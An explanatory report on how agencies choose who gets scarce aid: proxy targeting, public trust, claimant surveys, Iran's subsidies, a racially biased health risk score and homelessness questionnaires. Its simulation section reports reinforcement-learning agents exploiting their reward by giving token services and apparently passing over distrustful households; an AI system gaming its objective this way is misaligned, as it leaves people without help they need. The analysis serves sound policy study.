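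Premand and Schnitzer also measured outcomes three to five months after the payments began. Food security had improved more, and food stocks had grown more, among recipients chosen by the proxy means test than among those chosen by the committees. However, the difference in food security was only marginally significant, and a separate hunger scale showed no significant difference between the methods. This is weak evidence that the money did more good when recipients were chosen for their low consumption. The budget still mattered more than the method. Because 85 per cent of households were poor and there was money for 43 per cent, even a perfect list would have left out about half of the poor.

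## Public trust as an aim: a simulated aid programme and surveys of benefit claimants

Distrust can leave needs unmet even when a service has places to spare. People who distrust an office may not apply to it, may turn away its visitors or may decline to donate organs that others need. An agency might therefore aim for institutional trust, people's belief that an institution acts as the public expects, to get help to those who need it. Governments already measure this trust. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) draws on a survey across member countries and treats public perceptions of AI as critical to whether governments can use it legitimately and effectively.

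Trust is also a proxy, though. An agency could gain trust among people who need little, or lose it by helping people the public dislikes.

### A village that can refuse help

Balepur, Pei and Sundaram (2025), in *Do You Trust the Process?*, simulated an aid organisation that brings a service, such as solar panels or cooking stoves, to a village of 15 households over 25 rounds. In each round it offers every household a service with a quality between 0 and 1, and its budget limits the total quality to 1. A household accepts with a probability equal to its trust, so one with a trust of 0.3 has a 70% chance of refusing an offer.

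After each round, every household updates its trust:

new trust = 0.5 × old trust + 0.5 × (0.8u + 0.2f).

Here u is the average quality of the services the household has received so far, and f is how fair things look to the household. The model calculates f as 1 minus the Gini coefficient of u across the household and its neighbours in the village network. The Gini coefficient measures inequality, and is 0 when everyone has the same and close to 1 when one person has everything.

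If the organisation shares its whole budget equally and every household accepts, each has a u of 1/15, or 0.067, and an f of 1, so the expression in brackets is 0.25. A household that starts with a trust of 0.8 drops to 0.53 after one round and 0.27 after five, while one that starts at 0.2 rises slightly. If everyone got an equal service worth almost nothing, trust would settle at about 0.20. Even the most generous equal programme that this small budget allows leaves households refusing three offers in four. Much of the lost trust in this village therefore comes from scarcity and from the numbers the researchers chose for the formula.

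Visible inequality damages trust more. If one household in a neighbourhood of five gets everything, f is 0.2 and the trust of the other four tends towards 0.04. A household with no neighbours always sees perfect fairness, and isolated households in the simulation kept more trust even when they received little. In this model, an organisation could therefore protect trust by stopping people from comparing what they received.

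### The organisation's reward

The organisation uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for each and gradually learns which actions earn the most. (One neural network proposes an allocation and another predicts how much reward it will bring.) The reward is

(1 − c) × (average u + share of households served)/2 + c × (budget − amount offered).

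The number c, between 0 and 1, is the weight the organisation gives to saving resources relative to helping people. Trust does not appear in the formula, so it matters to the organisation's objective only because a household that refuses a service adds nothing to the average or to the share served.

The formula also rewards minimal services. The table shows the reward for four simple allocations, assuming every household accepts. A token service costs almost nothing but is just good enough to count as serving the household.

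| Allocation | c = 0 | c = 0.25 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.75 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole budget, shared equally | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0 |
| A token service for everyone | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 1 |
| A token service for one household | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |

Spending the budget beats handing out tokens only when c is below 1/31, or about 0.03. Each extra unit of budget spent on services raises the average u by 1/15, half of which counts, so it adds (1 − c)/30 to the reward and subtracts c. An organisation with c at 0.25 puts three times as much weight on helping as on saving, but its best strategy is still to give everybody next to nothing.

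### Three agents with different knowledge of trust

Balepur and colleagues trained three versions of the program, which they call agents. The trust-unaware agent does not take trust into account. The trust-aware agent is given each household's starting trust and the rule for updating it. The learned-trust agent is given only the rule, and estimates the starting values from which households accept offers and which refuse. It starts by treating every level of trust as equally likely. In the basic calculation, a household that has accepted three offers and refused one has an estimated trust of (1 + 3)/(2 + 4), or 0.67.

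The researchers tried the five values of c in the table with seven levels of average starting trust, from 0.20 to 0.80. They ran each combination five times, with a new village and a newly trained agent each time.

When c was 0.75 or more, both the trust-aware and trust-unaware agents learned to give everyone almost nothing. The organisation scored well, but households lost trust. The fairness measure stayed quite high because all households received similarly little. When c was 0.25 or less, the agents served many households, and the organisation did much better when average starting trust rose from 0.50 to 0.67.

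Fairness was worst at c = 0.5, where one or two households received a small service and most got almost nothing. Balepur and colleagues say the agents struggled to balance the two aims. The table supports this, since giving every household a small service would have scored far higher than giving one to a single household. The village's poor results at this setting came from poor training as well as a poor objective.

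Knowing about trust also made the clearest difference at c = 0.5. When average starting trust was below 0.67, the trust-aware agent earned more reward than the trust-unaware one, but the village was no fairer and no more trusting. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the agent used its knowledge to skip households that were likely to refuse. They did not test this, but it is plausible because, under the reward formula, an offer costs the organisation the same whether or not the household accepts, so offers to distrustful households bring a lower return. If a real agency behaved this way, it would first pass over the people who distrust it because it once failed them. When starting trust was higher, the trust-aware agent produced more fairness and trust but less reward.

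The learned-trust agent shared services more equally and largely avoided the collapse in fairness at c = 0.5 and 0.75. In most settings it beat the trust-unaware agent on both fairness and trust, but the organisation's own score was lower. Balepur and colleagues think this is because its estimates avoid extremes. An agent that starts with an estimate of 0.5 and records only a few refusals never rates a household as certain to refuse, so it keeps making offers.

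They also tried a quota. If the organisation served fewer than half the households, its reward fell by half the share of households left unserved, or by 0.5 if it served nobody. At c = 0.25 the quota helped both the organisation and the village, and at c = 0.5 it made the village fairer and more trusting but left the organisation worse off. At higher values of c, the organisation gave small services to some households to limit the penalty, and the resulting inequality lowered trust further. The quota counts only how many households are served, so an organisation can meet it with token services. A minimum quality for each service would address that more directly.

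The simulation of 15 households shows that, under its assumptions, an organisation can learn more about people's trust without treating them any better, because its objective gives it no reason to. It does not show how often this happens. The researchers chose the weights in the trust formula and tried no others, and they plan interviews to find out whether the formula resembles how people gain and lose trust. They also accept that a real agency would struggle to observe enough refusals to estimate anybody's trust with confidence. Every household in the simulated village benefits equally from a service of a given quality, so the model cannot test whether the organisation would miss needier households.

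### Claimants and everyone else

A real agency that aims at trust has to decide whose trust to count. Taxpayers and claimants may want different things from a benefit, and only claimants risk going without help if they distrust the agency.

In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) asked both groups about a common trade-off. Software can decide benefit claims faster than officials, but it may wrongly reject more of them. They worried that a bad balance between speed and accuracy would make people who need benefits less likely to apply, for fear of being falsely accused of fraud.

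In the first of their three surveys, 987 people chosen to resemble the American population by age, sex and ethnicity considered 36 versions of an AI system. A fifth of them were claiming benefits. Each version was one to six weeks faster than officials, who took eight weeks, and made 5 to 30 per cent more wrongful rejections. For each version, people marked a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI program). About half answered for themselves, and the rest as they thought the other group, claimants or non-claimants, would.

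The second survey covered 1,462 people in Britain, about half of whom received Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes. Officials took four weeks, and the AI cut that by up to three weeks. This time the researchers paid people three pence for each guess that came within five points of the other group's average.

| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wrongful rejections people would accept for one week saved (percentage points) | 2.4 | 5 |
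| How much lower claimants scored the AI than non-claimants did (points) | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| Non-claimants' error when guessing claimants' answers (points) | +6.4 | +4.2 |
| Claimants' error when guessing non-claimants' answers (points) | −4.8 | −0.9 |

In every trade-off, claimants were on average less willing than non-claimants to let the AI decide. The gap was modest on a 100-point scale, and in some versions it almost disappeared.

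American non-claimants scored the AI 5.9 points higher than claimants did. When they tried to answer as claimants, their guesses were 6.4 points too high, so they were about the same as their own opinions. In Britain, with money at stake, non-claimants moved only about a quarter of the way from their own view to the claimants' real one. Having claimed other benefits in the past, knowing a claimant or expecting to become one made no detectable difference.

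Dong and colleagues conclude that claimants understand non-claimants better than the reverse. The British figures support this, since the claimants' small error could be due to chance. The American figures give it little support, because claimants there also guessed close to their own opinions.

The third survey asked 800 Americans, half of them claimants, to choose between pairs of AI systems. It told them that officials take 40 working days and wrongly reject 30 per cent of claims. According to Dong and colleagues, halving the AI's waiting time raised the chance that people would choose it by 11 percentage points among claimants and 19 among non-claimants. Raising the rate of wrongful rejection by half, to 45 per cent, lowered the chance by 58 points among claimants and 64 among non-claimants. By interpolation between the tested levels, non-claimants would accept a wrongful rejection rate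 of roughly 35 per cent in return for halving the wait, and claimants about 33 per cent.

Surprisingly, claimants put less weight than non-claimants on both speed and accuracy. People waiting for money might be expected to care most about speed, and people who could lose it to care most about errors. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants care about things that the survey did not ask about and that non-claimants fail to recognise. The survey gives mixed support to the idea that claimants understand non-claimants better than non-claimants understand them. Claimants judged fairly well how much non-claimants care about speed, but misjudged how much non-claimants care about accuracy by 8 points, as much as non-claimants misjudged claimants.

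The British survey did ask about trust, and the versions of the AI that people least wanted were also the ones they said would most reduce their trust in the government, with correlations of 0.77 among claimants and 0.84 among non-claimants. The loss of trust was more closely linked to extra errors than to slowness. Telling people that claimants could appeal to a human official did not significantly change their preferences, although they believed the appeal would exist.

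All the respondents came from an online panel, and the surveys divided them by whether they were receiving benefits at the time. People the system had wrongly rejected and eligible people too wary to apply would therefore usually count as non-claimants, even though their distrust matters most for unmet need.

### How an average outvotes the people affected

Suppose a ministry will introduce an AI system if the public's average score for it is above 50. Non-claimants give it 52 and claimants, who are a fifth of the population, give it 46, a gap about the same size as in the surveys. The average is 0.8 × 52 + 0.2 × 46 = 50.8, so the ministry introduces a system that claimants would rather not have.

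For the claimants to prevail, their answers would need more than a third of the total weight, which means counting each claimant more than twice as much as each non-claimant. The ministry could defend this weighting by arguing that claimants bear the consequences. It could not get the same result by asking non-claimants to consider the claimants' view. If non-claimants made the same error as in the American survey, they would guess that claimants give the system 52.4, and the ministry would conclude that everybody approved.

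A survey in Pennsylvania shows a similar problem with race. In Lin, Schwanke and colleagues' *The Public Algorithms Survey in Allegheny County* (2023), 37 per cent of residents agreed that governments should use algorithms in social services, compared with 71 per cent for transport. Between 11 and 13 per cent of non-White residents strongly disagreed with using them in social services, compared with 6 per cent of White residents. For public housing, the figures were 11 to 15 per cent and 4 per cent. The respondents were volunteers from a research registry, and the researchers weighted their answers to match the county's population.

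Only 8 per cent of residents said they had heard of any algorithm that the city or county used to help make decisions, although both had been using them for years. Because people cannot lose trust in an agency over a tool they have never heard of, high trust may mean either that an allocation is fair or that nobody has noticed it, as with the isolated households in the simulation.

### Prisoners, teachers and the first vaccines

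Aiming for public approval is even riskier when the people in need are unpopular. In *Exploring the roles of trust and social group preference*, Lünich and Kieslich (2022) surveyed 1,602 adults in Germany in early 2021, when the country had too little COVID-19 vaccine for everyone. Respondents first rated how they would feel about giving various groups priority, on a scale from 1 to 5. Teachers averaged 4.31 and prisoners 2.09, although both groups faced a high risk of infection.

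Each respondent then read one of four versions of a decision, in which either a computer system or the country's standing commission on vaccination had put either teachers or prisoners first. Respondents said how far they accepted the decision, agreed with it, recognised it and were satisfied with it. Together, these answers measured how legitimate they found it. Decisions that put teachers first scored 3.34 out of 5, and those that put prisoners first scored 0.66 less.

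Trust in the decision-maker had almost no relationship with how legitimate people found the decision, whichever group came first and whether a computer or the commission had decided. The researchers had expected people who trusted the decision-maker to be more forgiving of a decision they disliked. On the more general question of whether computers should be used to distribute vaccines, people who trusted AI were more willing to see this happen.

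This weakens the argument that an agency should build trust so that it can later draw on it to do something necessary but unpopular. An agency that wanted its decisions to look legitimate would put teachers first even if it had evidence that prisoners were in greater danger. The experiment did not establish which group needed the vaccine more, and reading about an imaginary decision is different from having to wait for a real vaccine while prisoners go first. But the preference it measured is strong, and a public body that ranks people partly by popular approval would build that preference into the ranking.

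Public anger can also be a good guide to unmet need. Lünich and Kieslich describe the system Bavaria used to assign vaccination appointments to people aged 80 and over and to younger people at high risk, such as medical staff. It ranked people by age, but gave everyone under 80 a random score between 80 and 100. An 80-year-old therefore ranked behind about 95 per cent of the younger group. Few 80-year-olds got appointments, people complained, and officials had to manually contact those the system had missed. A survey would show the same fall in trust whether people were objecting to a fault like this or to help for prisoners, so an agency has to find out what they are objecting to before it changes the ranking.

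### Iran's cash subsidies

Iran's Targeted Subsidies Plan may have won trust without closing the gap it was meant to reduce. Under the plan, the government cut its energy subsidies in late 2010 and began paying people cash instead. The government now sorts households into ten income groups, or deciles, using a database with 260 kinds of information, including income, property, foreign trips and bank transactions.

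Hassan Bashiri, a computer scientist at Hamedan University of Technology, modelled the plan in a chapter of Ahrweiler and Gilbert's *Participatory Modelling and Simulation to Improve AI-based Public Social Services* (2026). His simulation has 230 households, whose incomes and property follow patterns in a 2 per cent sample of the real database. Every month for ten years, the government pays hypothetical amounts of $200 to each person in the poorest decile and $150, $100 and $50 to those in the next three. Households spend most of the money and save the rest, and a few suddenly grow rich or go bankrupt. The model sorts everyone into deciles again each year.

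Few households moved far. Inequality fell a little, but a "substantial income gap persists" between the poorest deciles and the richest. Bashiri blames forces outside the plan, chiefly inflation, sanctions and the falling currency. He cites official inflation figures for February 2024 of 55 per cent for the poorest tenth of households and 45 per cent for the richest.

He also says that the plan has won public trust, which he attributes to the data behind it and to the government's yearly review of the deciles and publication of the changes. As evidence, he cites his own earlier chapter. The simulation adds no evidence, because his published description of it, *The Targeted Subsidies Plan Model* (2023), covers income and property but includes no measure of trust. Another Iranian study, *Targeted Subsidies Policy and Social Cohesion in Iran*, found that selective cash support increased trust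 in the government at first, but then caused discrimination, protest and tension.

If the plan is popular, one likely reason is that nearly everybody gets the money. The first payments went to every citizen. *Social protection in Iran* reports that the government has repeatedly tried to remove the wealthiest people from the list and failed, mainly for political reasons. Baghishov (2025) reported in *Iran plans to pull plug on cash subsidy payments for most citizens* that the labour minister said close to 80 million people were receiving subsidies, at a cost of about 250 trillion rials ($433 million) a month, and that the government planned to stop paying about 18 million of them. Equal payments would be about $5.40 per person a month. Sharing the 18 million people's money among the rest would raise that by 29 per cent.

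So poor Iranians receive too little partly because of whom the government pays, and a better ranking could reduce the shortfall at the same cost. Inflation has probably done more harm. Iran International puts the original payment at about $40 a month in 2010 and its real value at about $15 by August 2013. That loss is far larger than anything the poor would gain if the government dropped 18 million people. In February 2026, after another steep rise in food prices, the government began the second phase of an electronic ration card, which bne IntelliNews' *Iran launches second phase of electronic ration card scheme* (2026) describes as controversial. It gave each person in eligible households a credit of 10 million rials ($6.25).

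## Extra care for the sick in the United States: spending used in place of illness

Many American health systems use predicted spending to choose which patients to consider for extra care. Spending looks like a more reliable measure of need than satisfaction or trust, which depend partly on what people expect. Insurers record every claim they pay, and very ill people usually cost more than healthy ones.

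High-risk care management programmes are meant for patients with complex health needs. They provide dedicated nurses, more appointments with primary care doctors and help with coordinating treatment. Because this is expensive, health systems use commercial risk scores to find the patients who should benefit most. Hospitals, insurers and government agencies all use such scores, which by industry estimates are applied to about 200 million people a year.

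Developers usually keep how their scores work secret. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had unusual access to one of the most widely used scores. A large academic hospital gave them each patient's score, the data behind it and medical records from the following year. Their main sample was 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White and no other race, all in primary care between 2013 and 2015. Of these patients, 71 per cent had commercial insurance and the rest had Medicare. Their average age was 51.

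Patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified automatically for the programme. For other patients above the 55th percentile, the hospital sent information to their primary care doctor and asked whether the patient would benefit from the programme. Patients below the 55th percentile got neither automatic entry nor this review by their doctor.

### Illness at equal scores

If a score measures need fairly, patients with the same score should be equally ill on average, whatever their race. With R for the score and Y for illness, the condition is

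E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White],

where E means the average. The researchers measured illness by counting each patient's active chronic conditions in the year the score was meant to predict.

The score failed this test. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active conditions, 26 per cent more than the 3.8 among White patients. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 points higher, a difference that earlier research links to 7.6 per cent higher mortality. The difference in blood sugar corresponds to 30 per cent higher mortality.

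To estimate how many places Black patients lost as a result, the researchers simulated swaps at the cut-off. They compared a White patient just above it with a Black patient just below, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The swaps raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

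The second figure, the study's most famous result, comes from swaps that only replaced White patients with Black ones. A ranking by illness would also bring in very sick White patients from below the cut-off, so the Black share would probably rise by less. The scores that the researchers later trained to predict illness raised it to between 27 and 29 per cent. The second figure is easy to misread, and PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow-up care in hospitals is racially biased* (2019) presented it as the share that would reflect the true proportions of the sickest Black and White patients.

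### How an accurate prediction becomes an unfair ranking

The score is a prediction of each patient's total medical spending in the coming year. The algorithm calculates it from the previous year's insurance claims, which record age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs. The algorithm does not use race.

The score predicted spending about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who compared predicted with actual spending would have found almost nothing wrong.

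A score that is accurate about spending can still be wrong about illness. Suppose four patients, A, B, C and D, compete for two places, and A and D have trouble getting to a doctor.

| Patient | Active conditions | Care received per condition | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | $3,000 | $18,000 |
| B | 5 | $5,000 | $25,000 |
| C | 4 | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| D | 3 | $3,000 | $9,000 |

1. A and D get less care for each condition, so their insurers pay less for them than for equally ill people.
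2. A model trained on the insurers' records learns to predict those lower bills, and in this example it predicts all four perfectly.
3. The programme treats the predictions as a measure of need and gives its places to B and C, who have nine conditions between them.
4. A, the sickest of the four, misses out. Ranking by illness would have chosen A and B, who have 11.

More generally, if spending c equals illness h multiplied by the care a person receives per condition, a, then h = c/a, so among people with the same spending, those with a lower a must be sicker. If spending were proportional to illness, the gap at the hospital's upper cut-off would mean that Black patients received about 79 cents of care for every dollar spent on equally ill White patients (3.8/4.8).

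In the hospital's records, Black patients had 58 per cent more active conditions than White patients on average, but their care cost only 12 per cent more. Their care cost $1,801 a year less than that of White patients with the same number of conditions, and $1,144 less than that of White patients with the same specific illnesses. Less of the spending on Black patients went to specialists and inpatient surgery, and more went to emergency visits and dialysis.

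The study could not determine why. Lack of insurance does not explain it, since everyone in the study was insured, but poorer patients may still struggle with transport, childcare or time off work. Doctors may also treat Black patients differently. Black patients have less trust in the health system, and some research traces this to abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left Black men's syphilis untreated. In a trial in Oakland, California, Black patients accepted more of the recommended preventive care when their doctor was also Black.

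Leaving race out of the algorithm did not help, because last year's claims already reflect these barriers. Someone who saw few specialists last year will probably see few next year, and the algorithm can predict that without using the person's race. More accurate predictions of spending would not help either, since patient A would still rank below patient C.

### Changing what the score predicts

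The researchers then trained three new models on two-thirds of their data and tested them on the rest. All three used the same method and left out race, but each had a different target, or label. One predicted total spending, another predicted avoidable spending (the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays), and the last predicted the number of chronic conditions that would be active in the coming year. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients whom each model scored highest.

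| What the model predicted | Share of all spending (%) | Share of avoidable spending (%) | Share of active chronic conditions (%) | Black patients (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5 | 18.7 | 10.5 | 14.1 |
| Avoidable spending | 14.2 | 21.5 | 13.0 | 21.0 |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1 | 18.2 | 14.8 | 26.7 |

Each model did best on its own target and reasonably well on the others, so the usual measures of accuracy would not have shown which to use. But the Black share of the top group nearly doubled between the first model and the last. The learning method was the same throughout, so the choice of target produced the difference.

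*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) compared simple and complex models of future spending, using the data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released, a synthetic copy that protects patients' privacy. It found that leaving out some predictors can make a score both fairer and better at finding sick patients. Some predictors, such as how often a patient sees specialists, may improve the prediction of spending mainly by revealing who has easy access to care. A health system that can only train its model to predict spending could therefore reduce the problem by leaving such predictors out.

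After finishing their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the developer, which repeated it on 3.7 million commercially insured patients across the country and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the developer then kept the inputs and training process but replaced the target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted spending. This reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758 conditions.

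The developer's results make this the clearest case of systematic under-service so far. Diagnoses and laboratory tests measured illness separately from the score, the comparison held the number of places fixed, race is a trait an observer could name in advance, and the pattern appeared in one hospital and again in national data. When they published the study, the researchers and the developer were still working on a version for general use. NIHCM, the foundation that funded the work, reported that the researchers were also offering other organisations free help.

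### Doctors had a chance to correct the ranking

Doctors could choose among everyone above the 55th percentile, so the score alone did not decide who joined the programme, which enrolled 1.3 per cent of the sample. The researchers compared the patients who joined with those whom other rules would have selected for the same number of places.

| Who gets the places | Black patients (%) | Share of all active chronic conditions (%) |
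|---|---|---|
| Patients who actually joined | 19.2 | 3.3 |
| Random choice among patients with similar scores | 18.3 | 3.4 |
| Highest predicted illness among patients with similar scores | 26.9 | 6.4 |
| Highest predicted spending overall | 17.2 | 4.7 |
| Highest predicted illness overall | 29.2 | 7.6 |

Doctors made very little difference to who joined the program. The share of Black patients was less than one percentage point higher than if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random, and that difference could easily be chance. Those who joined were also no sicker than patients chosen at random would have been. Doctors had only partial control over who joined, because eligibility also depended on where patients received primary care and whether they had kept the same insurance.

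With places for 1.3 per cent of patients, ranking by predicted illness would have reached people with 7.6 per cent of all active conditions, while ranking by predicted spending would have reached people with 4.7 per cent. The proxy shortfall is therefore at least 2.9 per cent of all conditions, since a perfect ranking by illness would have reached more. There were too few places for most sick patients under any ranking, although many people with a single chronic condition do not need a dedicated nurse.

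The third row suggests a cheaper remedy than a new commercial score. A hospital could keep the number of places it gives to each band of the spending score, but give them to the patients in that band with the highest predicted illness. That would nearly double the share of conditions the programme reaches.

### The case for spending as a target

A health system has good reasons to care about spending, because the programme exists partly to reduce it and money saved on one patient can pay for another's treatment. Obermeyer and colleagues themselves call the developer's choice reasonable. Better care could plausibly save the most money on patients with the highest future costs.

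But care management mainly prevents the crises that put people in hospital, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home. For a payer that wants savings, the relevant target is therefore avoidable spending, and predicting total spending is a poor way to find it. In the experiment, the patients selected by the model trained on total spending accounted for 18.7 per cent of avoidable costs, hardly more than the 18.2 per cent for the model trained on illness. The figure for the model trained on avoidable costs was 21.5 per cent, and the Black share of its top group was one and a half times that of the total-spending model. Even a payer interested only in money would have had reason to change the target.

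Counts of recorded illnesses can also be inaccurate, because a doctor has to diagnose a condition before it appears in the records. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) examines a model that uses a patient's age, race or ethnicity, and body mass index to predict whether a doctor has diagnosed them with diabetes. Compared with a measure that also used blood tests, the model underestimated the risk of diabetes in every group, with the largest underestimates for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. Economic incentives may also affect which diagnosis codes hospitals record, according to *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020).

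If the hospital's doctors missed more illness among Black patients, the true gap at equal scores was larger than 26 per cent, which strengthens the 2019 finding. It also weakens the proposed remedy, because a score trained on diagnosed conditions would still rank some of those patients too low. Laboratory results can help identify missed illness only in people who have been tested.

One possible correction is to model access to care. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) treats diabetes as something the data does not show directly and lets the threshold for a diagnosis depend on whether a person has insurance. Trained only on diagnoses, this model predicted the true risk of diabetes better than ordinary regressions did. But it needs some outside knowledge of how much insurance affects diagnosis. The hospital's patients also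 all had insurance, so their barriers to care would be harder to model.

The sickest patients may not be the ones who gain most from care management. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) points out that the programme's designers replaced expected benefit with need, and then need with cost. The experiments with new targets address only the second substitution. Some very ill patients may already have excellent care, or may be too ill for extra appointments to help, while someone with two badly managed conditions could avoid years of complications. To find out who benefits most, a health system would have to compare similar patients with and without the programme, ideally by allocating some places at random.

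### Whether spending is still the usual target

In 2019, spending was the standard target throughout the industry. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a 2016 evaluation by the Society of Actuaries, which compared the ten most widely used algorithms by how accurately they predicted cost. There is little evidence on how far this has changed. The 2024 published version of *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* still says the algorithms for these programmes are often designed to predict future spending, but it relies on the 2019 study rather than a survey of the market.

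Insurers use algorithms widely. In *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*, one payer organisation describes using them in almost every part of its business, including care management. This description does not establish what the algorithms predict.

Researchers have published few audits of how such tools affect patients. *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Health*, a federal evidence review, found 58 relevant studies among 11,500 citations. Of these, 17 examined how algorithms affected racial and ethnic disparities, and the other 41 dealt only with ways to reduce bias or disparities.

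### US rules on clinical algorithms

Since May 2025, a federal civil rights rule has covered these scores. The rule, reproduced in AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, forbids health care organisations that receive federal money from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through the tools they use in patient care. McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* explains that the definition of a tool includes those that assess a patient's health or determine eligibility.

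The rule also requires organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure any of those traits, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. Checking inputs is an awkward way to find a badly chosen target. The score in the 2019 study did not use race, so a hospital would have had to identify it only because it used age and sex. A hospital would not have to identify a score that used none of the listed traits, although the general ban would still apply. DLA Piper (2024) noted that the rule did not directly address implicit bias.

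A hospital might list the score and still miss the problem. HHS, the federal health department, confirmed in a letter that the rule does not prescribe how to look for discrimination. The score would pass a test of whether it predicted spending equally well for Black and White patients, and the hospital would find the problem only if someone compared the patients' health.

Enforcement is also uncertain. The American College of Radiology warned that changing priorities, a reorganisation at HHS and the removal of online guidance had made the department's intentions less clear. In October 2025 a federal court struck down the parts of the rule on gender identity. HHS announced in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the protections against racial discrimination.

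Hospitals will soon have less information about the predictive tools in their health record software. Since January 2025, developers of certified software have had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool the software includes, such as its intended use, training data, validation and known risks. On 28 December 2026, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a deregulatory rule from the federal office for health information technology, ends both this requirement and developers' duty to manage the tools' risks.

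Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises the office's reasons: clinicians rarely read the information, the requirement discouraged investment, and other regulators are responsible for the safety of algorithms. HHS expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion. Most public comments opposed removing the requirement, and some argued that the information's real readers were the hospital staff who buy and oversee software. That objection is a good one here, because a purchasing committee can refuse to buy a score with a badly chosen target, while a doctor seeing a patient can do little about it. But the requirement never covered every health score, because it applied only to tools offered through certified software.

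The same article describes a recent case in which outsiders could see what an algorithm was doing. Medicare is testing AI in six states for advance approval of certain treatments, and pays the companies that run it partly from the savings on denials. Records released after a lawsuit showed that the AI in Texas approved 62 per cent of requests, and that the approval rate rose to 84 per cent after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not, which they could do because those requests were sent to them for review. At the hospital in the 2019 study, the programme did not bring sick patients to a doctor's attention if their spending score was below the 55th percentile.

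In *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, Runquist (2026) urges health systems, as federal requirements narrow, to check tools for bias before buying them and to include transparency requirements in their contracts. Runquist also notes that the evidence is deepest on bias against Black patients and has gaps for other groups. To find out whether its score misses sick Hispanic or Asian patients, a hospital would have to use its own records to compare how sick patients with the same score are across groups. A small hospital may have too few Hispanic or Asian patients near the cut-off to tell.

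## Questionnaires that score vulnerability: US homeless services and Catalan social work

American homeless services seldom have evidence as solid as the blood tests a hospital can use to check a risk score, so they ask people how ill, traumatised or endangered they are and add up the answers. The federal housing department requires communities that receive its homelessness funding to run a coordinated entry system, which gives everyone who seeks help the same assessment. The stated need is vulnerability, and policy prioritises the households at greatest risk.

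For years the usual assessment was the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index–Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool), written by the Canadian consultancy OrgCode and the American charity Community Solutions. Staff can administer it with little training. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) report in *Street-Level AI* that more than a thousand North American communities have used it.

### From answers to a type of housing

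The questions cover housing history, health, risks and daily life. In St. Louis, Missouri, the questionnaire has separate versions for single adults (35 questions), young people (41) and families (54). A single adult gets one point for sleeping outdoors, one for having been homeless for at least a year, and one for having been attacked or having tried to harm themselves or somebody else. Most points are all or nothing, so someone who has been homeless for ten years gets the same point for it as someone who has been homeless for one.

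For single adults, the total runs from 0 to 17 and points to a type of housing.

| Score | What the community considers |
|---|---|
| 0–3 | No housing programme |
| 4–7 | Rapid rehousing: help with rent for up to two years |
| 8–17 | Permanent supportive housing: lasting help with rent, plus intensive support from a caseworker |

Homeless Hub's *New Research on the Reliability and Validity of the VI-SPDAT* (2018) explains that communities also use the scores to order their waiting lists. Scoring 8 instead of 7 can therefore get a household lasting help rather than two years' help, if a place is available. In St. Louis, 287 of the 1,584 households in the assessment records for 2021 to 2024 received rapid rehousing, transitional housing or permanent supportive housing. With that many places, even a perfect questionnaire would have left more than four in five households without any of the three.

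### Whether the score measures vulnerability

Researchers have found problems with both the reliability of the VI-SPDAT (whether the same person gets much the same score whoever asks the questions) and its validity (whether people who really are vulnerable get high scores). Among 1,495 people assessed between 2014 and 2016, the total score did not significantly predict who would return to homeless services, but the type of housing people had received did. Frontline staff have also complained that the score doesn't reflect the vulnerability of people with mental illness or addictions.

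The finding about returns to homelessness is weaker evidence against the score than it looks. If high scorers get the most intensive housing, and that housing works, they may return no more often than anybody else. Petry, Hill and colleagues studied returns among single adults in 16 communities between 2015 and 2018. They counted only people who had already left homelessness for housing, so their results exclude anyone who was never housed. They also cautioned that administrative records do not allow a formal test of validity. A better test would follow deaths, injuries and hospital stays among people still waiting for housing.

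Reliability is also hard to test. A person may score higher at a second interview because they have become more vulnerable, or because they trusted the second interviewer more. NLIHC's *Research Identifies Limitations to Reliability of Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tools (SPDATs)* (2025) summarises a study of the VI-SPDAT and three related tools that examined both the consistency of assessors and changes in people's vulnerability over time.

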